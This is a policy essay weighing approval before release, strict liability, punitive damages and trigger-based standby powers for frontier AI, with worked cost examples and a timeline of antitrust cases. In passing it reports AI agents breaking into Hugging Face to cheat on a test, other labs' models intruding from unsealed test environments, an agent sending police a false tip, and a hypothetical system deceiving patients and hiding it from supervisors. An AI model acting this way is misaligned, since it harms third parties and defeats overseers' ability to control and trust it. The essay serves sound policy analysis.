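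The case for approval also assumes that delay costs little compared with the harm a review could prevent. Nobody has the numbers to test this, but invented ones show what it requires. Suppose a new model would add $100 billion a year to the economy compared with the model it replaces, so a 90-day review costs about $25 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion, the review is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of one by more than half a percentage point. If reviewers catch only half of the dangerous models, the risk without review would have to be at least 1%. Reviewing a model that is only slightly better than the last costs less, but there is also less to find, which is one reason most supporters would require approval only for the most capable systems.

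Delays also add up. A developer that produces a new generation every six months, and then waits three months before using it to build the next, would complete four generations in three years instead of six. The loss would be smaller in practice, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. For Amodei, the purpose of the wait is to slow development. Those who think faster progress saves lives will see the slowdown as a harm, and a greater one if foreign or open-weight developers, whom an American regulator cannot hold back, catch up in the meantime.

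### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Sacks used the term for Amodei's November plan, and in September he had already called the alarm about AI a political ploy by the major companies. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested a safety researcher's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated".

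One suspicion about leading AI companies is that they want strict rules that smaller rivals cannot meet. Another is that they want weak rules, to forestall strict ones. The best evidence so far supports the second suspicion. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law.

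Anthony Cimino, head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out things the company would like to see in law. Some of Amodei's ideas about pace were too new to include. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that offering a weak bill as a starting point still signals what a company would settle for. The November plan, as written, is stronger.

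Several critics of the companies want regulation and object only to who designs it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to regulate. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, takes a similar view. The usual reply to this objection is that the government should set the standard. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Public Citizen and Consumer Reports, which has no obvious reason to protect Anthropic, asked for binding standards written by the government and for compulsory independent audits.

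*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes the same reply for an early version of the FRONTIER Act. In that version, CAISI would decide what risk is acceptable, with advice from security agencies and outside experts, and verifiers would report to it at least twice a year. But if a verifier found a model too dangerous, an attorney general would still have to go to court. The verifier would therefore be more independent of the company, but slower to stop it than a licensing regulator.

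### Protection for the companies already ahead

Bolt (2026), in *Congress Wants to Hand Big AI a Government-Protected Monopoly*, warns that regulation would entrench the largest firms, and a comment in Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raises the same possibility. A $20 million review would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue 0.1% of that revenue, and a company with $200 million 10%. Delay is probably the bigger problem. During a three-month review, an established developer can keep selling its old model, while a newcomer whose only product is under review earns nothing.

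Supporters reply that thresholds would exempt small firms. The FRONTIER Act's duties grow with the size of the developer, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies from a set amount of computing power. This would protect most start-ups, but not one about to cross the threshold and become a serious competitor. Amodei's proposed wait is easier to defend on this point because it applies to a model much stronger than those before it, so it would mostly hold back the leading developer. Requiring approval for every advanced release, as in the MONITOR Act, would burden leaders and challengers alike.

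Competitors who agree to slow down risk breaking antitrust law, and AI companies have asked for an exemption. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (The Patriot Post, 2026) objects that antitrust law need not be "suspended so you can form a cartel". If the law required a wait before release, the companies would not need such an agreement. They would still get a slower race that none of them could have arranged alone, so it is fair to ask what the public gets in return.

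### What the regulator would check against

The hardest objection for supporters to answer is that there is no agreed test for a safe model. The government's informal reviews show what approval looks like without one. In August 2026 Senator Mark Warner and four colleagues complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Senators asked which officials decide on a model's release and under what legal authority, and named seven bodies that might be involved (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

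One reply is that a law can set a deadline for writing the standards. The bill described in Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) would give a new official 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they manage risk, and to write rules for licensing the verifiers. Requirements for these documents are easier to write than a limit on how dangerous a model may be, and Hashim and colleagues say that the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards.

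Vague standards also make refusals hard to challenge. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, ran into this problem with an earlier bill that would have required permits for advanced AI. A commenter on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill* wanted technical experts to decide whether a model qualifies and judges to check only that the process was fair. But if the experts have no written standard, a judge has little to check their decision against.

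Missing standards can also be a reason for caution. On Malgieri and Pasquale's reasoning, a developer that cannot show its system is safe should not be allowed to use it. Applied strictly to frontier models, this comes close to a ban, because current methods cannot prove that a very capable model is harmless. An approval system therefore needs a rule for inconclusive evidence. Under a licence, the model stays off the market while its safety is in doubt, whereas a fixed waiting period like Amodei's lets the company go ahead when the time is up unless the government intervenes. A waiting period can work with imperfect tests, but it gives up much of the protection that approval is supposed to provide, because a regulator who is unsure or understaffed will let the model through.

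## The case for acting after harm

Approval before release is hard to run without an agreed test for a safe model. Some critics, from two camps that agree on little else, conclude that governments should let developers release models and then respond to any harm. Free-market writers doubt that anyone can foresee AI's dangers well enough to write sensible rules about them. Some legal scholars think the dangers may be enormous, and would make developers pay for the harm they cause because neither regulators nor developers know how to make AI safe.

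### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long defended "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be able to create new products without prior approval. He calls the alternative the "mother, may I" approach in R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer (2025) contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" policy with America's "try-first" one, which he credits for American leadership in computing. He makes an exception for technologies that pose "a concrete, near-term threat", as R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* puts it.

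To manage a risk, a regulator has to define the harm, detect it, and find a remedy that works reliably and costs less than the harm would. *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, argues that regulators cannot fully define the harms of large language models. Customers put the models to countless uses, and even their developers cannot explain particular outputs, so nobody can list all the harms in advance. Any official list will mostly contain problems that people have already met, such as biased answers. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) therefore favors case-based rules for specific applications. A regulator may know much more about what goes wrong when a bank uses a model to score loans than about what could go wrong with the model in general.

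Thierer adds that states already have general laws for dealing with actual harm. He quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they would to anything else. A lender that discriminates using software breaks the same law as one that discriminates without it, and nobody has to decide beforehand whether the software is dangerous.

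Early rules can also be hard to remove once they turn out to be wrong. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, cite a 1992 American law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. They also think regulatory barriers to nuclear power have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing the pollution from other fuels. They don't share Thierer's conclusion, but they agree with him that governments have been very bad at predicting technology.

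The claim that existing law is enough looks doubtful. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud a customer. Negligence law seldom covers purely financial losses, so the customer might have nobody to sue. Classifying software as a product would open the way to other claims, but state courts haven't clearly settled whether it is one.

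The claim that unknown harms cannot be regulated in advance applies only to rules that have to name the harm. Other rules control how a harm could get out, whatever it is. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were trying to cheat on a test, a motive few legislators would have thought of, but a duty to seal off test environments would still have covered the case. Slabe (2026) recounts in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the break-in and found three intrusions from environments it had failed to seal because of a misunderstanding. Lack of knowledge also weakens enforcement after harm, because by AEI's own account people cannot detect an unknown risk even afterwards, and courts cannot punish harm that nobody has noticed.

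These writers mostly doubt that anyone can predict irreversible harm well enough to regulate it. AEI does accept that when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown, "waiting and learning" at some point stops being prudent and the state should block a release. That leaves open how a government would recognise that point. Winter and Bullock reply that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that starts once the danger is obvious will be too late. They also suspect that support for a hands-off policy depends on an unstated doubt that AI will become very powerful, since hardly anybody wants private citizens to be free to buy nuclear weapons.

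Thierer's position allows for more rules than the slogan suggests. In his testimony, he wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models and give the federal testing body, CAISI, oversight of their safety, with extra authority if needed. He was also open to new transparency requirements and "tailored liability rules". Agents that attack real companies would seem to count as a concrete, near-term threat.

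### Strict liability and the question courts ask

Some defenders of permissionless innovation oppose strong liability. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow who has written with Thierer, argues that AI's norms are too new for courts to rely on existing liability law, and that differing state rules would hurt small developers. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) is a reply to Frazier by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who wants liability to be the main way of making AI safe.

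Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, starts from the premise that AI developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Economists often recommend a tax in such cases, and a carbon tax works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it. Nobody can measure the danger of a training run like that, but when an AI system does harm, people can often trace the harm to a particular system and its developer. Weil therefore prefers to charge developers for the harm itself.

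Weil thinks ordinary negligence law would not charge enough because courts ask too narrow a question. If a driver in an SUV runs somebody over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil applies this to a developer that runs all the standard tests before a criminal gets around its model's safeguards to run a huge scam. The developer would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold, because the court would not ask whether the developer should have released a model it understood so poorly.

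Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil would extend it to frontier AI. Regulators would then not have to define a safe model, and the developer, who knows the model best, would decide which precautions are worth their cost.

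Strict liability and negligence differ most for precautions that nobody uses yet. Suppose a new technique would cost $30 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm. A court applying negligence would not expect a developer to use a method that is not yet established, so the developer would gain nothing by paying for it. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the harm, so using the technique would save it $20 million. This matters for AI because the established methods may not be good enough. Strict liability is also simpler for courts, which would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a field that changes every few months.

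Weil thinks strict liability would discourage a release only when its expected harm approaches its benefits. Ramakrishnan objects that developers do not collect all the benefits. Suppose that a model which finds flaws in software would help attackers do $100 million of damage and help defenders prevent $300 million, but would earn its developer only $60 million. A strictly liable developer would withhold the model, even though releasing it would do more good than harm. A court applying negligence can take the benefits to defenders into account. Weil proposes subsidising such benefits through grants or prizes. But the government would then have to judge which models deserve the money, and much of liability's appeal was that it avoided that kind of judgement.

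Liability may also change victims' behaviour. Gans has also modelled AI services that help both attackers and defenders. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), a company that expects the AI provider to cover its losses has less reason to protect itself, so compensation weakens defence and raises attackers' profits. In his model, the best level of liability is sometimes partial but never full.

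Strict liability also faces legal obstacles. Porcaro (2026) supports it in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, but admits that courts have traditionally reserved it for activities that threaten physical harm, while the OpenAI agents stole data. Ramakrishnan adds that a dangerous ability stops looking abnormal once many models have it, and that it is hard to draw a line between finding flaws in simple code and attacking a power grid.

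Legislatures could settle these points by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is held inside a laboratory. In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) reports that the idea gained support after the summer's incidents, but warns that it could hold back open-source AI. A law limited to catastrophes, however, covers the cases in which the developer is least likely to be able to pay.

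### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil accepts that strict liability alone fails here, because defendants may be unable to pay for the harm they cause (the judgment-proof problem) and because nobody can sue over human extinction. He proposes that courts collect the money earlier, by awarding punitive damages after accidents that could easily have been much worse. A defendant pays these damages on top of compensation.

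He imagines an AI system that recruits patients for the trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so the jury divides that amount among the hundred patients, awarding each another $20 million. A developer that expects such awards has a reason to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, even though it could never pay for the damage if one happened.

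An award of $2 billion is enough only if the small accident is almost certain to happen and reach court. If only one such system in ten causes a small accident that reaches court, a developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference. In general, the right award is the cost of the catastrophe divided by the number of smaller cases per catastrophe.

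American courts would resist awards like these. They normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and Weil concedes that most victims of AI could not prove either. Even in his simpler version, the award is 200 times the compensation. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the US Supreme Court upheld an award of $10 million to a company that had lost $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from punishing a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. Almost all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside a lawsuit about a drug trial.

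Weil replies that state courts could reform the doctrine and that legislatures could enact the scheme, which would also let developers know the rules before the first case. A statute could remove the need to prove malice but not a constitutional limit, so the size of the awards would remain open to challenge.

The jury would also have to put a dollar value on the risk of a disaster that never happened. The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard this would be. The agents took the answers to a test, which were worth little, so nearly the whole award would depend on how likely something worse had been. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of it would add $1 billion to the award, and a one-in-a-million chance would add $1 million. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by at least that factor of a thousand.

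Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk, and earlier, when they know less. After an accident, a jury can at least see how the system failed and hear experts from both sides. This is a fair point, but regulators can often manage with a rougher estimate. An official deciding whether to require a cheap precaution needs to know only that the risk is above some low level.

### If no smaller case comes first

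The scheme depends on small accidents being much more common than catastrophes. If there are 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, a $5 trillion disaster requires an award of $5 billion per accident, which a developer with $50 billion could pay. If there are only ten, each award would have to be $500 billion. And if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself, nobody ever pays. Weil acknowledges that this could happen, but in 2024 he saw no strong reason to expect it.

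Events since then partly support him. OpenAI called the Hugging Face episode a "warning shot", according to Slabe, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions by their own models. But future systems may be better at hiding. In Weil's example, the recruiting system gets caught because it misbehaves for a small gain, whereas a more capable one might behave well until it could achieve something bigger. Accidents involving today's models do not show how often that kind of system would reveal itself.

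Developers might also prevent the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, they could train a model not to lie to patients without correcting the underlying cause of the lying. Weil acknowledged this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the uninsurable catastrophic risk. This removes the reward for superficial fixes, but where those fixes are the cheapest, it also removes the punitive damages for the catastrophic risk.

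Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is that liability discourages developers from looking for danger and reporting it. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder. According to Kahn, the company seems to have found this out only by searching its old logs. A company that might owe billions for such a discovery has a reason not to search. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks government or neutral experts urgently need the power to make sure developers investigate their models' risks.

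Liability would not cover some irreversible steps. If a developer publishes its model's weights and a terrorist uses them to build a weapon, the victims might be able to sue the developer. But if publication helps rivals catch up, and another company then rushes to release a dangerous model, nobody could plausibly sue the first developer. Weil thinks this may justify regulating open release directly.

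For the remaining gap, he suggests compulsory insurance and, if near misses turn out to be rare, approval like that required for new drugs. A government would have to build that approval system before it knew how rare near misses were, because it might find out only from a catastrophe that no near miss preceded.

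## The case for combining the two

Weil would hold approval in reserve in case near misses turn out to be rare, so for him the right mix of regulation and liability depends partly on what people learn over time. Other writers and legislators build on that idea and treat action before and after harm as stages. At first the state would mostly collect information and let developers release their models. Stricter powers would apply after a trigger, which is a stated event such as a failed safety test. A standby power is legal authority to order a stop or a fix that officials may use only after the trigger.

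The main attraction of combining the two is that it costs less than reviewing every model. If a new model adds $100 billion a year to the economy, as in the earlier example, a 90-day review of every model costs about $25 billion each time. If officials instead stop one model in ten for 14 days to check an alarming result, each stop costs about $3.8 billion, or an average of $380 million per model. The saving is worth having only if the trigger identifies the dangerous models in time, and the main proposals try to do this in different ways.

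### Reports, audits and a power to suspend

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, only seven weeks after the discussion draft of its predecessor, the Great American AI Act (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the bill's three tiers. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Companies in the middle tier, which have earned over $50 million and spent $1 billion or more on development in three years, would also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor to certify that they follow it.

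The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Each developer in this tier would hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, that can see all of the company's operations and records. The organisation would judge whether the company's framework is good enough, which is much harder than checking that the company follows it. Every six months it would send its findings to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company could not edit them first.

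This system mostly produces information, but it also gives the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend the development or deployment of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An early version would have sent an attorney general to court instead. Because the power covers development, it could in principle have stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during internal testing. But the Secretary would have had to know about them, and OpenAI itself took about two months to grasp what they had done. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, was trying in August to add language on containing models, a duty that would apply before there was any incident to report.

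King supports the bill but finds two gaps in its thresholds. A developer must pass both the revenue and the spending figure to reach the top tier, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would miss it. It would also miss the middle tier and face only the basic duties. The second gap is in the definition of a frontier model, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Under Secretary could raise that number but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing.

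A threshold written into a statute can quickly go out of date, as nearly happened in California. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that a few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model underlying its leading system. They would let an agency define which models are covered, because an agency can change a threshold faster than a legislature can.

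Trahan had revised the bill by late November, and the largest change is that it now sets a federal minimum that states can exceed. The July version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and disclosure of catastrophic risks, to prevent what *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) called a patchwork of state regulations. The Great American AI Act had already drawn criticism for overriding state law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) judged it the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking, according to Hashim and colleagues.

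According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, the revision also extends reporting to incidents involving critical infrastructure or deception by a model, adds civil penalties for near misses, and guarantees access for verifiers working inside the company. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the Great American AI Act's earlier definition of a critical incident required no actual harm but, unlike the state laws, left out models that deceive people to escape their developers' controls.

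The penalties could help or hurt, depending on what they punish. A developer that pays for the near miss itself saves money by not looking for near misses, which is the problem Ramakrishnan raised about liability. If it pays only for hiding a near miss, reporting is cheaper.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

The FRONTIER Act would make outside checks compulsory, whereas *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes making them voluntary and rewarding developers that accept them. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies. A developer could choose one, show that it meets a higher standard of care than the law normally requires, and receive a certificate. In return, it would be immune from tort claims over users' misuse of its models. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would still apply.

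Ball wants the private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, because nobody yet knows which approach works best. They would certify companies rather than models, because developers update their models almost every week and thresholds written for one way of building models missed the reasoning models that came next. A private body could also pass safety information between laboratories, which might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

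Whether developers would join depends on how much they fear lawsuits. Suppose certification and the precautions it requires cost $40 million a year. A developer that expects to pay $60 million a year in damages for misuse will join. But if courts rarely hold developers liable for what criminals do with their models, as Weil expects under ordinary negligence law, the expected damages might be only $5 million a year, and the developer will stay out. The offer is therefore most attractive where liability is strict, so Ball's scheme depends partly on Weil's.

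Victims also lose, because if a criminal uses a certified model to defraud them, they can sue only the criminal, who may be impossible to find. The scheme benefits the public only if the extra precautions prevent more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have. A careless developer with few assets gains the least from legal protection, since it could not pay large damages anyway, so the scheme may miss the firms that most need checking.

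Competition among private verifiers could also favor lenient ones, including under the FRONTIER Act. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, praised the Act for creating "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement that Capitol Releases carried. King expects developers to avoid verifiers known for slow or incompetent work, but developers may also avoid those known for finding problems. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select.

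King answers that the Commerce Department can revoke the licence of a biased or careless verifier. That works if officials can recognise biased work, and they need their own experts to do so.

### Paying to be ready

Winter and Bullock would build up the government's expertise before deciding on most of the rules. Under their strategy of "radical optionality", the government would avoid strict regulation for now and spend heavily on its ability to regulate well at short notice. This resembles option value, except that the state keeps its own choices open while the model goes on sale.

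A combined system would depend mainly on information from developers, who would publish what they safely can and send more sensitive details to a federal agency. Auditors would check both. Winter and Bullock think the burden would be very small. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. Officials abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

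They would also protect employees who warn the government about a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal. California's SB 53 protects only employees whose work concerns catastrophic risks.

Nothing further would happen to most developers unless a trigger occurred. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met. Before any model can help design a virus, for example, an agency might write a rule requiring stronger security for models that can. Developers would know the requirement in advance, and the agency would not have to draft it in a crisis.

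They would spend almost any amount of money on this preparation, even if there were a 95% chance of wasting it. Suppose an agency costs $2 billion a year and has only a 5% chance of lowering the risk of a $5 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. The expected benefit is $2.5 billion, which is more than the agency costs. But money may not be the main constraint, because by their own account it takes years to recruit scarce experts and set up secure testing. The calculation also leaves out harm to innovation, which they limit by choosing light duties. A power to suspend a company's main product may not be a light burden, since investors will take it into account before anyone uses it.

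Winter and Bullock also argue against strict licensing now. They say that research would continue in authoritarian states, so restrictions in democracies might not lower the long-term risk, and that powerful AI could itself prevent a disaster such as a pandemic. These arguments are stronger against a ban than against a short review, which would let democratic countries keep developing AI.

### Evaluators inside the company

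The SAFE AI Act would intervene earliest of these designs. Its discussion draft, which Targeted News Service dates to 2 December, would have government evaluators inside AI companies test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Combined with the Commerce Secretary's power to block a release, this testing is close to the approval that the MONITOR Act would require. The draft also adds tools for use after release, which according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office include incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger".

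Hashim and colleagues also describe the liability rule as ambitious. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably have used such a rule, since OpenAI did not intend its agents to break in. Ball would protect developers when a user misuses a model, while the draft would make them pay when the model does something nobody asked for. A legislature could adopt both because they cover different cases, though courts would have to sort out disputes in which a user tricks a model into going further than the user intended.

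The evaluators would make the company's own reports less important, but the government has to find and pay them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also argues that testing before release binds developers only as far as the federal testing body, CAISI, has the staff to keep up. It adds that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors. The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. If an evaluator cost $500,000 a year, including equipment and support, that would pay for 40 at each of five laboratories.

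During the 18-month wait for most of the draft's measures, a developer that produces a new generation of models every six months could produce three. If the evaluators are among the later measures, the Secretary would have the power to stop a model during that time but no evaluators to advise on when to use it.

### One trigger from measurement to appeal

The emergency powers in these proposals mostly depend on judgement. Bureau of AI observes that "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI Act and "emergency" in a shutdown power that California's governor recommended in November are not measurable thresholds. Officials would have to interpret these terms under pressure.

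The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October comes closer to a numerical threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These figures set how large the harm must be but not how likely, so a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths might or might not qualify.

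A law could use a test result instead. Suppose a verifier must let each model try 200 times to take over a sealed copy of a water company's network, and the trigger is a success rate above 5%. A model that succeeds 14 times, or 7%, would meet it. The table's 72-hour deadline comes from Anthropic's draft, which gives evaluators that long to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. The other deadlines are invented.

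| Day | Who acts | Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Verifier | Finishes the test | None set |
| 3 | Verifier | Reports the result to the Commerce Department | 72 hours |
| 5 | Commerce Secretary | Suspends the model for 30 days | 48 hours |
| 6 | Developer | Shuts off access and secures the weights | 24 hours |
| 13 | Developer | Appeals, with a larger test | 7 days |
| 20 | Federal judge | Upholds or cancels the order | 7 days |
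| 35 | Commerce Secretary | Renews the order or lets it lapse | 30 days from the order |

The developer has reasonable grounds to appeal. With only 200 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%, so it may be below the trigger. If the larger test has 1,000 attempts and 70 succeed, the range narrows to about 6% to 9%, and the judge should uphold the order. If only 30 succeed, the judge should cancel the order, and the public will have lost two weeks' use of a model that never met the trigger.

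Someone has to bear the loss while the evidence is uncertain. In the table, the developer bears it, because the model is shut off before the judge rules. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) explains that under Anthropic's draft, a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model. If the Secretary had to ask the judge on day 5 and the judge took a week, the model would be shut off on day 13 instead of day 6, a long delay if attackers already have access to it.

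The longest delay, however, comes before a dangerous ability is measured. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers report every six months, so an ability that appeared a week after one assessment could go unmeasured until the next. Testing each model before the company uses it, as the SAFE AI Act would require, would save far more time than speeding up the courts.

The developer also has to be able to carry out the order. If a hospital has built its booking system on the model, a sudden shutdown could itself cause harm. Bureau of AI therefore recommends that companies document how to disable each important system and what would stop working, and then practise the shutdown.

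### Too late, or approval by another name

Supporters of approval object that a trigger may apply only when it is too late to help. Anthropic's draft requires an imminent risk, and a developer may already have posted the model's weights by the time anyone can show such a risk. A narrow trigger may also be worse than none if, as Hashim fears, it makes a dangerous release harder to prevent. The word "only" in Anthropic's draft could have that effect. The draft's list does not cover a model that helped to make a chemical weapon, and the law might rule out stopping such a model on other grounds.

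One reply is to base the trigger on what a system can do instead of on imminent harm. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", whether or not any harm is near. Legislators can also set the trigger well below the dangerous level, like the 5% success rate in the example. This gives some warning if abilities grow steadily. But if one model succeeds 1% of the time and its successor 60%, the successor has passed the safety margin before anyone measures it.

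Better inspection would partly answer the objection that triggers depend on what firms report. Verifiers can report directly to the government, evaluators can work inside the company, and employees can report concerns. None of this helps if a model hides its abilities during tests, but such a model would also pass an approval test.

When the evidence is unclear, licensing keeps a model off the market, while a standby power leaves it in use. That is a good reason to prefer licensing for harms that a society might not survive. For harms it can repair, there is good reason to prefer a standby power, since most models will probably never meet its trigger.

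Opponents of regulation expect standby powers to become an approval requirement in practice. A developer that could lose two weeks of sales after a release has a strong reason to ask the Commerce Department for its opinion first and wait for the answer. Recent events support them. By October, Conner (2026) was calling the Trump administration's supposedly voluntary review a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had not published the framework for the review, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Hashim and colleagues report that in December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

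Defenders of standby powers can answer that this happened without a statute, and that a statute could limit officials as well as empower them. In the example, the model stays in use if the Secretary does nothing by day 5, and a suspension lapses after 30 days. The government has to cite a test result, which a judge can check. These limits help a developer that is willing to challenge the government, but one that depends on government contracts may still prefer to ask permission.

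Winter and Bullock accept that giving an agency flexible authority over such an important technology is risky, so they would limit the scope of its powers and keep it answerable to Congress and the White House. But the White House set up the voluntary review and then the deadline for auditors, so its oversight would do little to stop the drift towards approval, and Congress and the courts would have to do so instead.

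## Does enforcement after the fact arrive in time? Antitrust cases against technology firms

Officials with a standby power could stop a model within days, but enforcement after the fact against technology firms has usually taken years. The longest record comes from antitrust law, which bars firms with great market power from unfairly shutting out competitors. Harm to competition is far less serious than a catastrophe, but it can be hard to reverse because a rival that has closed or lost its users rarely comes back. Authorities in these cases therefore had good reason to act quickly.

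The dates below start with the first complaint or official inquiry. A binding remedy here means an order or settlement that the firm had to obey, even if it was still appealing.

| Case | First complaint or inquiry | Formal case | First ruling | First binding remedy | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US v. Microsoft | August 1996 | May 1998 | April 2000 | November 2002 | Last appeal failed, June 2004 |
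| Google Shopping (EU) | November 2009 | November 2010 | June 2017 | September 2017 | Google lost its last appeal, September 2024 |
| Intel (EU) | October 2000 | July 2007 | May 2009 | May 2009 | Court cut the remaining fine, December 2025 |
| US v. Google (search) | 2019 | October 2020 | August 2024 | September 2025 | Both sides appealed, early 2026 |
| FTC v. Meta | 2019 | December 2020 | November 2025, for Meta | None | FTC appealed, January 2026 |
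| Meta and AI assistants (EU) | October 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026, interim | June 2026 | Meta appealed, August 2026; main case open |

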